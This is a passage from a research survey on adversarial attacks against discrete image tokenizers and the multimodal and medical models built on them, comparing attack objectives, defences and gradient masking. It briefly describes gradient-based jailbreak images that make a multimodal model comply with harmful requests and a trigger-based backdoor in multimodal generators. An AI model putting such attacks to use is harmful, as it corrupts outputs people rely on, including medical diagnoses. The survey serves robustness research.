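Bhagwatkar and colleagues give no success rate for either attack in their paper or on their project page, and six examples are too few to establish one. The number of steps can also matter a great deal. Schlarmann and colleagues' targeted attacks on LLaVA with the original CLIP, at 2/255, needed 10,000 steps rather than 500 to succeed every time. The failure of a 2,000-step attack on three images is encouraging for the hardened UniTok, but it is weak evidence that targeted attacks can't succeed.

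### Why it is cheap to harden only the tokenizer

Every attack step in adversarial training needs a forward and a backward pass. These passes go through the language model if the loss depends on its answer, but only through the tokenizer's encoder if the loss is the distance between embeddings.

The saving depends mainly on the relative size of the two networks, and for the small FuseLIP-S it was only 2.2-fold. Bhagwatkar and colleagues give no timing for UniTok. If its encoder has about 300 million parameters, which is typical of vision transformers in its size class, the complete UniTok-MLLM is about 24 times as large, and the saving per update could be similar. Memory use also falls, because the computer doesn't have to store the language model's intermediate results for the backward pass.

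Developers can also reuse the trained tokenizer for different tasks. The tokenizers in the classification and question-answering tables were trained the same way, and neither task required changes to the networks that process their output.

Malik and colleagues found that adversarial training of LLaVA helped only once its encoder was robust, which is also consistent with focusing effort on the image encoder. No one has reported the same experiment for UniTok-MLLM.

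Fine-tuning the language model on clean images passed through the hardened tokenizer would be an addition that takes less compute, since it needs no attack steps. The language model learned from the original tokenizer's output, and hardening changes some of the tokens even for clean images, so this fine-tuning might recover part of the 7.8 points lost. It is uncertain whether it would also preserve the robustness.

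The saving in compute doesn't extend to testing. The embedding attack barely affects hardened tokenizers, so every reliable test has to compute gradients through the full language model at least a hundred times per question.

### Other language models with image tokens

UniTok-MLLM is one of several decoder-only models that take images as discrete tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also list Chameleon, Show-o and Selftok, and cite Emu3 for its image generation, but they test none of these four. As of October 2026, there seem to be no published tests of Emu3 or Show-o with small perturbations.

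*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) describes an earlier attack, on Chameleon. The attacker has full access to the model and searches for a single image that makes it comply with harmful requests, with no limit on how much the image may be distorted. This shows that discrete tokens don't prevent gradient-based attacks on a decoder-only model, but the results can't be compared with robust accuracies, which are measured within a fixed perturbation radius.

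*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) covers another threat to models that generate both text and image tokens, in which an attacker tampers with the training data or the model so that a trigger later causes harmful output in more than one modality. Hardening a tokenizer against small perturbations is not designed to stop this, because the fault is in the model's own weights.

Newer tokenizers have also overtaken UniTok in ordinary performance. *WinTok* (2026) keeps the multi-codebook quantisation and reports a score 3.3 points higher on POPE, a test of whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in the picture. *UniWeTok* (2026) raises the number of possible codes from 2^96 to 2^128. UniTok's hardened encoder can't simply replace theirs, because each tokenizer has its own embeddings and codebook. The training method should work on them too, since it needs only images and the original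 encoder, but each would need its own fine-tuning and end-to-end test.

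## Encoder-decoder models and the reconstruction of attacked images

A detokenizer can rebuild a picture from the tokens of an attacked image, which shows what the altered tokens now represent. CLIP has no detokenizer. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used reconstructions to compare tokenizers, and then two kinds of attack. Detokenizers also produce many of the outputs of encoder-decoder models such as 4M, where an attack could lead to a wrong depth map or object outline.

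### TiTok's and FlexTok's reconstructions

Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the untargeted embedding attack for 2,500 steps at 4/255 and 8/255, then passed the resulting tokens to each tokenizer's own detokenizer. TiTok's reconstructions were the most distorted. FlexTok's were the least distorted, and their subjects were still clearly recognisable. Yet 100-step embedding attacks had been about equally effective against Imagenette classifiers built on the two tokenizers.

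In *FlexTok*, Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues (2025) describe a tokenizer that turns an image into an ordered sequence of up to 256 tokens. During training, they keep a random number of tokens from the start of the sequence and drop the rest, so the encoder learns to put the most important content first. In most of their examples, fewer than 16 tokens capture what the image shows and how it is laid out, and later tokens add detail.

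FlexTok uses finite scalar quantisation instead of a learned codebook. It reduces each embedding to six numbers and rounds each number to one of a few fixed levels. Three numbers have eight levels and three have five, which gives 8³ × 5³ = 64,000 possible tokens. A full sequence holds about 4,087 bits, two and a half times as many as TiTok's 1,664. The detokenizer is a generative model that gradually turns random noise into an image, guided by the tokens. It learns to produce a plausible image from any number of tokens.

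Bhagwatkar and colleagues suspect a structural difference between the tokenizers but don't identify it. Several parts of FlexTok's design could contribute:

- When an embedding crosses a boundary, at least one of six numbers moves by one level. In TiTok, a crossing replaces all 64 numbers of the codebook entry.
- The attack gives every token's shift equal weight. The first 16 tokens are only 6% of the sequence, so the attack has no particular reason to concentrate on the ones that describe the subject.
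- The detokenizer fills gaps with plausible content, so a damaged code may still give a clean-looking picture.

The detokenizer can't be the whole explanation. It receives only the tokens, so if the subject is still recognisable in the reconstruction, the tokens must still encode it. The classifier on FlexTok is a single linear layer, and it may fail because it can't use information that a large generative network can. Decoding only the first 16 tokens of attacked images would show whether the early tokens still encode the subject.

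A reconstruction's appearance is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will perform. FlexTok's reconstructions look best, but its classifier fails. FuseLIP often gives the right answer from TiTok's altered tokens, even though TiTok's reconstructions look worst.

The comparison also rests on a few example pictures, not on measured rates. Some of the difference may not come from the attacks, since Bachmann and colleagues report that FlexTok reconstructs clean images better than TiTok. They score clean reconstructions with mean absolute error and DreamSim, a learned measure of visual similarity. Using these measures to compare each tokenizer's clean and attacked reconstructions would give a fairer comparison.

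### Aiming at an image or at a label

Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared two targeted attacks on UniTok, each run for 100 steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The embedding attack pushed the image's embeddings toward those of a chosen image, while the end-to-end attack pushed the classifier's prediction toward a chosen class. Both made the classifier mislabel the attacked image, but they led to different reconstructions.

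After the embedding attack, the reconstruction visibly overlapped with the target image, and the classifier mislabelled the reconstruction too. After the end-to-end attack, the reconstruction stayed close to the original image and showed no elements of the target class, and the classifier labelled it correctly.

The two objectives explain much of this. UniTok represents an image by 256 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and the embedding attack tries to make all of them match the target's. The detokenizer then receives something close to the target's code. The end-to-end attack only needs the target class to score higher than the original one. Near the clean code z, the difference between the two scores is roughly

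s(z + Δ) ≈ −m + w · Δ

where m is the lead of the original class and w is the direction in which the target class gains fastest. The label changes once w · Δ exceeds m, and the shortest shift that achieves this has length m/‖w‖.

Suppose every number in the target image's code differs from the original's by 1. The distance between the two codes is then √16,384 = 128. If w has length 1 and m is 8, a shift of just over 8 along w is enough to change the label, which is about one sixteenth of that distance. The shift also needn't move the code towards any picture of the target class. The classifier's output changes a lot because it depends only on the code's component along w, while the detokenizer uses the whole code, which has changed little.

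The quantiser forces the end-to-end attack to change some token indices, but the attack can find changes that affect the label and barely affect the picture. This explanation is an inference, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues don't report how many indices each attack changed or how close the codes came to the target's.

With a hardened tokenizer, the classifier correctly labelled both the attacked images and their reconstructions under both attacks. These results also come from a few published examples, without success rates.

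A developer might try to detect attacks using reconstructions. In the examples on the original UniTok, comparing the input with its reconstruction would expose the embedding attack, and comparing their labels would expose the end-to-end attack. But an attacker who knows about these checks can include the detokenizer in the optimisation and look for a perturbation that passes both. Nobody appears to have tested such checks on UniTok against an attacker who does this.

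### Earlier attacks on autoencoders

Researchers attacked the reconstructions of variational autoencoders (VAEs) long before the first study of attacks on tokenizers. A VAE compresses an image into a continuous code and rebuilds the image from that code. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a scenario in which two people save bandwidth by sending each other only these codes. An attacker gives the sender an altered picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns its code into a request for money. Discrete tokenizers also compress images, so the same scenario applies to them.

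Kos and colleagues found a difference between attacks that resembles the difference found with UniTok. They trained a classifier on the codes of a frozen autoencoder for handwritten digits, then attacked the classifier. It gave the attacker's chosen label every time, but many of the reconstructions did not show the chosen digit. When they instead moved the image's code towards the target digit's code, almost every reconstruction showed that digit.

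They also tried an attack that compared the reconstruction itself with the target's. On photographs of house numbers, only about 5 of 100 reconstructions could pass for the target digit, compared with about 85 when they attacked the code. On faces, though, attacking the reconstruction worked better. It took about three times as long as attacking the code because every step had to run the decoder.

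The untargeted version of their attack on the code usually failed because they limited the perturbation with a penalty, and the distance between codes could grow without bound and outweigh the penalty. Bhagwatkar and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the perturbation radius.

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, concluded that autoencoders are much harder to attack than classifiers. For 25 pairs of original and target images, they tested 100 values of the penalty on distortion. The closer the reconstruction came to the target, the more the input had to change, and this trade-off was nearly linear. Distortions as small as those that fool classifiers barely changed the reconstructions.

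In their explanation, a classifier's raw scores also change roughly linearly, but converting them to probabilities hides this. With two classes, moving the wrong class's score from 3 below the correct class's to 3 above it raises the wrong class's probability from about 5% to 95%. A reconstruction has no comparable threshold at which it suddenly switches from the original image to the target.

This supports the account of UniTok's end-to-end attack, but the general conclusion may not carry over to modern tokenizers. Tabacof and colleagues tested small networks on black-and-white digits and colour photographs, and even in these tests the photographs were much easier to attack. In the UniTok examples, a perturbation of 8/255 is enough to blend another image into a reconstruction.

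An attacker might also change the code directly rather than the image. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) describes small changes to a VAE's code that make the decoder fail, including one attack that aims for an all-black picture. It proposes adversarial training as a defense. An attacker with access to stored tokens couldn't make arbitrarily small changes to them and would have to replace whole indices. The natural limit on such an attack would be the number of indices replaced rather than the distance between the original and altered codes.

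### How images enter 4M and Unified-IO

In *4M*, Mizrahi, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained one encoder-decoder transformer on seven kinds of data: colour images, captions, depth maps, surface normals (the direction each surface faces), segmentation maps (the type of object at each pixel), bounding boxes and CLIP features. Tokenizers turn all of these into indices. In their reference model, a 224 × 224 pixel image becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 tokens. The encoder looks up a learned vector for each index, and the decoder predicts the indices of the requested output. For a depth map or an image, a detokenizer then turns the predicted indices into pixels.

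When 4M receives an image only as tokens, an altered token can affect every output. 4M can also use each finished output as input for the next. Mizrahi and colleagues chain outputs this way to keep them consistent. Under attack, a mistake in the segmentation map could carry over into the caption, and their agreement would make both look more credible.

*4M-21* (Bachmann, Kar and colleagues, 2024) extended the model to 21 kinds of data, including edges, human poses and image embeddings from the encoders DINOv2 and ImageBind. To search for images, 4M-21 predicts an embedding for the query and returns the images whose embeddings are most similar, so an altered token could bring up the wrong images. The tokenizers use 8 tokens for a body pose and 16 for a whole-image embedding, compared with about 196 for a depth map, so one wrong token probably matters more in a pose than in a depth map.

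Both models also accept images as plain pixels, through a linear layer that replaces the tokenizer. Bachmann and colleagues use pixel input when they adapt 4M-21's encoder to tasks such as classification and object detection, and they discard the decoder. An attacker can compute exact gradients through such a system, as with CLIP.

*Unified-IO* (Lu, Clark and colleagues, 2022) cuts each 384 × 384 input image into 576 patches and passes the pixels through a linear layer, without converting them to tokens. Its tokenizer, a VQ-GAN with 16,384 codebook entries, handles only output images, which include greyscale depth maps and coloured segmentation maps. The tokenizer's encoder prepares the target outputs during training, and in normal use only its detokenizer runs.

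| Model | How an input image enters | What an altered input code could affect |
|---|---|---|
| 4M | Tokens or pixels | Captions, boxes, depth, normals, segmentation, CLIP features and generated images |
| 4M-21 | Tokens or pixels | The same, plus poses, edges, image descriptors and image search |
| Unified-IO | Pixels only | Nothing, because the input has no token code |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues name all three models as users of discrete tokenizers, and the survey *The Evolution of Multimodal Model Architectures* (2024) groups Unified-IO with models that have discrete inputs and outputs. For images, however, only Unified-IO's outputs are discrete, so an embedding attack on its VQ-GAN wouldn't change how it processes an input image. It could still be vulnerable to an end-to-end attack, which would work on the pixels and the transformer directly.

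### What the tokenizer results suggest about 4M

Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not attack any of these three models, and as of October 2026 there seem to be no published attacks on them or defences for them. For 4M's token route, the best available evidence comes from other tokenizers. TiTok, UniTok and FlexTok all proved vulnerable without adversarial training. 4M's image tokenizer also consists of a learned encoder and a quantiser and was not adversarially trained, so an attacker could very probably change many of 4M's input tokens.

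It is harder to predict how much this would damage the outputs. Like FuseLIP, 4M learns its own vector for each index and is trained with hidden tokens but not wrong ones, so testing it with the embedding attack alone might make it, too, look safer than it is.

Depth and segmentation would be useful outputs to test because a request for a depth map, unlike many questions, gives no hint about the particular scene. Generated pictures would be harder to judge by eye because the diffusion-based detokenizers that the 4M-21 paper describes for colour images, like FlexTok's, can produce a plausible picture from a damaged code.

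The label-free defence should work for 4M when it receives tokens, as it does for FuseLIP, without retraining the transformer. It would not protect 4M when it receives pixels. Defending against attacks on pixel input would require adversarial training of 4M's own encoder, much as for CLIP.

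## Medical image tokenizers: changed tokens and changed answers

MedITok is a tokenizer for medical images such as X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. Ma, Ji and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Ma and colleagues who built UniTok, describe it in *Unified Medical Image Tokenizer for Autoregressive Synthesis and Understanding*. They started its encoder from UniTok's weights and kept UniTok's eight codebooks of 4,096 entries. They trained it on more than 33 million medical images, then on 2.4 million images with captions, and used no adversarial training in either stage.

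In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali and colleagues attacked MedITok, UniTok and two other general-purpose tokenizers. One has a single learned codebook (VQ-16, from the image generator LlamaGen), and the other uses finite scalar quantisation (FSQ), the rounding scheme in FlexTok. They tested three kinds of image, each with two possible diagnoses: chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), retinal photographs (diabetic retinopathy serious enough for a referral, or not) and close-ups of skin lesions (malignant or benign). Each test set had 256 images, half from each class.

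### Three paths from tokens to a diagnosis

Loughzali and colleagues call a tokenizer's failures path-dependent because an attack can ruin the diagnosis on one path from image to answer and leave it usable on another. On their reconstruction path, the detokenizer rebuilds the image and an ordinary image classifier diagnoses it. On the token path, a linear classifier works directly on the tokenizer's features. On the generative path, a language model receives the features and answers questions about the scan.

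The study compares uses of a tokenizer and has no continuous encoder as a control, so it can't isolate the effect of quantisation. Loughzali and colleagues argue that agreement across the three image types would make the vulnerability "a property of discrete quantization itself". That doesn't follow, because CLIP encoders have no quantiser and are just as easy to attack.

### Crossing a boundary, or going well past it

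The study tracks two quantities inside the tokenizer. The flip rate is the share of tokens whose index changes. Displacement is the distance the pre-quantisation embeddings move from their clean positions. The flip rate can't exceed 100%, but displacement can keep growing after a token has flipped. Displacement has a different scale in each tokenizer, so its values are comparable only within one tokenizer.

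One attack, M1, targets the reconstruction path end to end. It backpropagates the classifier's loss through the detokenizer, the quantiser and the encoder, so the attacker needs the correct label and access to every part. The other two, M2-unb and M2-sat, need only the tokenizer's public weights. They resemble the embedding attack of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, but they push the embedding toward the nearest cell boundary rather than in any direction.

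If a is the codebook entry chosen at position i for the clean image, a margin of this kind is

g_i = ‖h_i(x + δ) − e_a‖² − min over b ≠ a of ‖h_i(x + δ) − e_b‖²

The margin g_i is negative while the embedding is in its original cell, zero at the boundary and positive beyond it. M2-unb ("unbounded") maximises Σ_i g_i. M2-sat ("saturated") maximises Σ_i min(g_i, 0), so moving an embedding further after its token has flipped does not increase the objective.

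Suppose four codebook entries lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an embedding starts at 0.3. M2-sat pushes it just past 0.5, where the token changes from 0 to 1, and pushing it further would not improve the attack's objective. M2-unb keeps pushing, perhaps to 2.8, where the token is 3. The flip rate is 100% in both cases, but the embedding moves about 0.2 under M2-sat and 2.5 under M2-unb, and the selected codebook vector moves three times as far under M2-unb.

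FSQ has no learned entries, so Loughzali and colleagues measured its margin to the nearest rounding threshold instead. Every attack ran for 50 steps.

The size of the radii is ambiguous. The main text measures them on pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so 2/255 is one step on the usual 0–255 scale, half what it would be elsewhere in this literature. Two appendix tables give the same results "in the pixel convention", which would make it two steps. Comparisons with other studies at the same nominal radius are therefore unreliable.

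### Which diagnoses survive

The study scores diagnoses by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a classifier gives a random diseased image a higher disease score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. The table shows averages over the three image types at 2/255. Its two AUC columns list clean images, M1, M2-sat and M2-unb, in that order.

| Tokenizer | AUC, reconstruction path | AUC, token path | Flip rate (%), M1 / M2-sat / M2-unb | Displacement, M2-sat / M2-unb |
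|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | 0.945 / 0.005 / 0.940 / 0.901 | 0.863 / 0.762 / 0.864 / 0.836 | 85.0 / 96.7 / 98.0 | 35.9 / 75.3 |
| MedITok | 0.954 / 0.000 / 0.951 / 0.923 | 0.919 / 0.744 / 0.868 / 0.239 | 81.3 / 99.3 / 98.6 | 21.6 / 50.2 |
| UniTok | 0.946 / 0.000 / 0.939 / 0.921 | 0.907 / 0.764 / 0.886 / 0.721 | 83.4 / 99.0 / 99.0 | 11.3 / 22.8 |
| FSQ | 0.847 / 0.000 / 0.842 / 0.850 | 0.855 / 0.780 / 0.764 / 0.769 | 43.7 / 96.5 / 80.6 | 1.7 / 1.8 |

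MedITok shows the reversal that the paper's title refers to. M1 destroys its diagnoses on the reconstruction path but leaves an AUC of 0.744 on the token path, while M2-unb barely affects reconstruction and lowers the token-path AUC to 0.239. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the classifier now tends to rank healthy images as more diseased than diseased ones. M2-unb doesn't use the labels, but with only two classes, pushing an image far from one class may often move it into the other.

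The other tokenizers show the reversal weakly or not at all. On VQ-16, M1 does more damage than M2-unb on both paths. On UniTok and FSQ, token-path AUCs under the two attacks differ by at most 0.05.

M1 also didn't target the token path. Its gradients come from a classifier of rebuilt images, so any harm to the linear classifier is a side effect. A fair test would attack the linear classifier end to end, which the study doesn't do. UniTok's zero-shot classifier, which also uses quantised features, got no ImageNet images right under an end-to-end attack. The differences between paths in these results therefore reflect how well an attack built for one path transfers to another. They give developers good reason to test the path their product uses, but the 0.744 isn't evidence that MedITok's token path can withstand an attacker who has labels.

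On the reconstruction path, a classifier can still diagnose from images that an attack has badly distorted. At 8/255, M2-unb raises the mean squared error of MedITok's rebuilt retinal photographs roughly 80-fold, yet the classifier reaches an AUC of 0.880 on them.

### Do changed tokens cause the harm?

The flip rate predicts the damage poorly. On FSQ, M1 flips 44% of the tokens and brings the reconstruction AUC to zero, while M2-sat flips 96.5% and leaves it at 0.842. On MedITok, M2-sat and M2-unb both flip about 99% of the tokens at 2/255, but M2-unb moves the embeddings more than twice as far, and only it ruins the token-path diagnosis.

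Bhagwatkar and colleagues had already found that failed attacks on TiTok change nearly as many tokens as successful ones. But they compared different images, and those on which the attack succeeded may have differed in other ways from those on which it failed. The medical study gives much better evidence that changing the indices is not enough for an attack to succeed, because M2-sat and M2-unb act on the same images at the same radius and have almost the same flip rate.

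Loughzali and colleagues go further and attribute the harm to displacement past the boundary. The results for FSQ fit this, since its two M2 attacks cause similar displacement and similar damage although their flip rates differ by 16 points. VQ-16 is a counterexample, because M2-unb more than doubles its displacement, from 35.9 to 75.3, but the token-path AUC falls only from 0.864 to 0.836. One possible reason is that VQ-16's quantiser normalises the length of each embedding, but the attack computed its margin without doing so, and may have produced changes in length that the quantiser removed. A large displacement can evidently do little harm, so its direction must matter too.

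How the next model represents a token probably matters too, since UniTok-MLLM reuses the codebook vectors and FuseLIP doesn't. Nobody has run M2-sat and M2-unb against FuseLIP.

More fundamentally, it is unclear what the linear classifier on the token path receives. The paper's methods section places the classifier after the quantiser, but the defences section describes it as taking features from before quantisation. If the defences section is right, the quantiser isn't on this path, so a flipped token couldn't affect the diagnosis. That would help explain why displacement predicts the damage and the flip rate doesn't. Ma and colleagues placed a linear classifier after the quantiser when they tested MedITok, but the attack study may have used a different setup.

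### Questions about a scan

The generative path uses LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA. Loughzali and colleagues attacked a research variant of it, though they call it a deployed model. MedITok's developers made this variant by replacing LLaVA-Med's image encoder with their tokenizer, training a projection on 500,000 captioned images and fine-tuning the language model on 100,000 questions with answers. They don't specify whether the projection takes features from before or after quantisation, so the uncertainty about the token path applies here too.

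The attacker used only MedITok's weights, without seeing the question or computing gradients through the language model. The test set had only 20 images of each type, with three questions per image. The first comparison covers questions about the kind of scan or the part of the body. The model answered 99 of these correctly on clean images. As a second control, Loughzali and colleagues added random perturbations of the same maximum size. Each cell gives the flip rate, the displacement where reported, and the share of correct answers, in that order.

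| Radius | M2-unb | M2-sat | Random perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98.7% / 50.6 / 59% | 99.5% / 24.9 / 96% | 28.3% / – / 99% |
| 4/255 | 99.8% / 65.1 / 13% | 99.9% / 32.2 / 97% | 54.5% / – / 99% |
| 8/255 | 100.0% / 71.3 / 1% | 100.0% / 38.6 / 98% | 74.6% / – / 98% |

(The accuracies match averages over all 100 questions of this kind, including the one that the model got wrong without an attack. The difference is negligible.)

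Between 2/255 and 8/255, M2-unb's flip rate rises by just over one percentage point and its displacement by about 40%, while accuracy falls from 59% to 1%. M2-sat flips every token at 8/255 and leaves almost every answer correct, but its displacement never reaches the level that M2-unb causes at 2/255. The results therefore don't compare the two attacks at equal displacement. That comparison would show whether the size of the displacement alone explains the difference in accuracy or whether M2-unb also moves the tokens in a more harmful direction.

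In one example, the model is asked which part of the body a retinal photograph shows. Its answer is still the eye at a perturbation of 2/255, although 98% of the tokens have changed. The answer changes to the brain at 4/255 and to the abdomen with a visible liver at 8/255.

The paper warns that ordinary noise from scanning, compression or transmission could cause the same failures without an attacker. The results with random perturbations point against this. Perturbations as large as the attack's changed up to three quarters of the tokens but left at least 98% of the answers correct. Compression artefacts aren't random noise, however, so they should be tested separately.

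### When the question is a diagnosis

Results on diagnostic questions are harder to interpret because the model is worse at answering them. When asked about pneumonia, it answers "no" for all 20 chest X-rays, ten of which show pneumonia. Its 50% accuracy therefore doesn't reflect any diagnostic ability that an attack could impair. Loughzali and colleagues excluded this question from their main results, along with one about the type of skin lesion, for which the model labeled benign lesions as cancers even without an attack.

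On the two remaining diagnostic questions, the model is right about retinopathy for 17 of 20 clean images and about malignancy for 16 of 20. M2-unb at 4/255 lowers these counts to 5 and 10.

On retinal images at 4/255, the model misses the disease in six of the ten diseased eyes that it had diagnosed correctly, and it reports disease in all seven of the healthy ones. On skin lesions, it had identified six malignant lesions correctly, and under attack it labels all of them benign at every radius, while it labels at most two of the ten benign ones malignant. The model seems to fall back on "benign" when it can't use the image, rather than reversing each diagnosis. If so, its answers are wrong for exactly the patients who need treatment, even though the attacker hasn't steered it towards "benign".

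M2-sat is less clearly harmless here than on the easier questions. At 8/255, it lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% on malignancy and from 85% to 70% on retinopathy, while random perturbations cause no drop. These drops amount to only three or four images per question, but a small shift in the codes could plausibly disturb a judgement that depends on a few tiny haemorrhages while the model still recognises a retina. The claim that flipped tokens do no harm is well supported for coarse questions about the image but only weakly supported for diagnosis.

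### More accurate and more fragile

MedITok has the highest AUC of the four tokenizers on clean images on both paths, but it loses the most on the token path under M2-unb. At 2/255, it loses 74% of its clean AUC on that path, compared with 21% for UniTok, 10% for FSQ and 3% for VQ-16. Its loss is the largest on each of the three image types.

Loughzali and colleagues conclude that training on medical images does not provide robustness, but they caution that other differences in training may contribute to the gap between MedITok and UniTok. MedITok's encoder began as UniTok's, so its greater fragility must come from its further training. That training used medical images, but its first stage also trained the quantised features to be closer to those of BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for biomedical images. A fairer test of medical data would continue UniTok's own training recipe on medical images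 and attack the tokenizer before and after.

### Six defences and an attacker who adapts

Loughzali and colleagues tested six defences on the reconstruction and token paths, but none on LLaVA-Med. The first adds noise to the pixels. The second adds noise to the embeddings at the quantiser and picks each token by majority vote over repeated roundings. The third fine-tunes the encoder on attacked images, and the fourth does the same for the detokenizer. The last two combine encoder fine-tuning with either quantiser noise or detokenizer fine-tuning.

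The table gives average AUCs under M2-unb at 8/255. It omits encoder fine-tuning combined with quantiser noise, which differed from encoder fine-tuning alone by less than 0.013 on the token path.

| Defence | MedITok, reconstruction / tokens | UniTok, reconstruction / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.947 / 0.913 | 0.937 / 0.903 |
| None | 0.697 / 0.104 | 0.856 / 0.409 |
| Pixel noise | 0.889 / 0.828 | 0.902 / 0.835 |
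| Quantiser noise with voting | 0.719 / 0.105 | 0.843 / 0.410 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.720 / 0.125 | 0.847 / 0.653 |
| Fine-tuned detokenizer | 0.869 / 0.104 | 0.890 / 0.409 |
| Both fine-tuned | 0.870 / 0.125 | 0.900 / 0.653 |

Fine-tuning the detokenizer can't help the token path, which doesn't use it. Pixel noise recovers most of the loss on both paths for these two tokenizers, but does almost nothing for VQ-16 and FSQ. The noise probably works by disrupting the attacker's precisely tuned perturbation. An attacker who adapts to the noise might well defeat it, as with the random noise that Malik and colleagues added for CLIP, but the paper reports no test of this.

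The fine-tuned models did face an attacker who knew about the defence and attacked the reconstruction path end to end with straight-through gradients. AUCs fell from between 0.858 and 0.996 to about zero for every tokenizer except FSQ. Loughzali and colleagues attribute the earlier scores to obfuscated gradients, also called gradient masking. But the new attack also had a different objective, since it used labels and M2-unb does not. The defences may have resisted only the label-free attack. Encoder fine-tuning kept a mean AUC of at least 0.800 against the margin objective it was trained on, but another attack with a different objective and norm also broke it.

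This failure is only weak evidence against the training method of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, which uses all of ImageNet and computes new attacks at every update. The medical study fine-tuned the encoder on just 128 images per dataset, using attacks computed once in advance. A model can learn to resist a fixed set of perturbations and still be vulnerable to new ones. Nobody has yet hardened MedITok against attacks using full-scale training.

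Quantiser noise comes with a mathematical certificate that small shifts can't change the outcome, but its AUC still falls to zero under M1 on every tokenizer. The noise is added after the encoder, so the certificate covers shifts in the embeddings, and only those up to a small multiple of the noise scale. The largest scale that Loughzali and colleagues list is 0.1, while M2-unb moves MedITok's embeddings by about 50 at 2/255. A certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. With FSQ, at least 98% of the chest X-rays and retinal photographs were certified, but accuracy was exactly 50%.

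## Quantisation as a defence in image classifiers

Researchers proposed rounding as a defence for image classifiers years before the first systematic study of attacks on tokenizers. They reasoned that rounding should often remove a perturbation that moves a value by less than one rounding step. They reported high robust accuracy for some of these defences, but in the best-documented case that accuracy disappeared once attackers found a way to compute useful gradients.

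### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding in 2018. It replaces each colour value x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a row of l bits:

τ(x)_k = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, like a thermometer filled to the sixth mark. The design is based on a theory that adversarial perturbations work because networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny pixel changes add up. Replacing the colour value with bits breaks that linear relation.

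At a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can move a colour value of 0.66 anywhere between 0.629 and 0.691 without changing its code. But the attacker can also lower a value of 0.62 to 0.589, which switches off the sixth bit. If colour values were spread evenly, more than half would be close enough to a threshold for the attacker to flip a bit. Thermometer encoding therefore removes only part of the perturbation.

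The bits change in jumps, so ordinary gradient ascent can't search for a perturbation. Buckman and colleagues tested their defence with an attack they designed to search over the discrete codes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then attacked the same design with a better gradient in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The table gives accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

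| Network | Designers' attack (%) | Attack by Athalye and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| Adversarial training alone | – | 47 |

Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1% at about half that radius. The encoded network with adversarial training did worse than one trained adversarially on plain pixels. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoded network had learned to resist the designers' weaker attack and could not adapt to the stronger one.

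### A smooth stand-in for the backward pass

Thermometer encoding is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence looks robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the design of the defence itself causes the problem. They distinguish three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation, such as quantisation, has no usable derivative. Random gradients vary with noise inside the defence, and vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations.

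Their remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the defended network unchanged in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the attacker replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For thermometer encoding, they used

τ̂(x)_k = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

which gives the original bits if every positive value is rounded up to 1. (The paper says to round down, which would turn almost every bit into 0.) The slope of τ̂ is 1 for every level below x and 0 for every level above it. For x = 0.66, the estimated gradient is therefore the sum of the gradients at the six bits that are switched on. The seventh bit, which a small increase might switch on, contributes nothing. The estimate is crude, but over many steps it points the search in a useful direction.

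The forward pass must keep the real quantiser. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes, the attack on thermometer encoding was many times less effective, presumably because it was optimised against a different network from the defended one.

The straight-through estimator is the simplest form of BPDA and uses the identity function as the stand-in. It suits any step whose output is close to its input, such as a tokenizer's quantiser. Athalye and colleagues used it to bypass two other defences, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which rounds colour values to fewer levels. Thermometer encoding needed its own stand-in because it turns one number into a row of bits, which doesn't approximate the input.

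Some defences also add randomness, so a gradient from one random draw can mislead the attacker's search. To counter this, the attacker averages gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues combined it with BPDA to attack image quilting, a defence that rebuilds each picture from small patches of clean images. They studied nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and one partially.

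### How to recognise gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is failing because of its gradients:

- A single-step attack does more damage than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
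- A much larger radius does not do much more damage.

They caution that gradient masking doesn't always produce these signs. The original tests of thermometer encoding had already shown one of them, as adversarial images made on a different network reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it. The hardened UniTok tokenizers showed another of the signs, since their accuracy under the embedding attack was often the same at 4/255 as at 2/255.

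Gradient masking can occur without any rounding. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers trained to keep as little information about the image as possible while still predicting its label. The hope, similar to that behind quantisation, was that a network that discards detail would also discard the attack.

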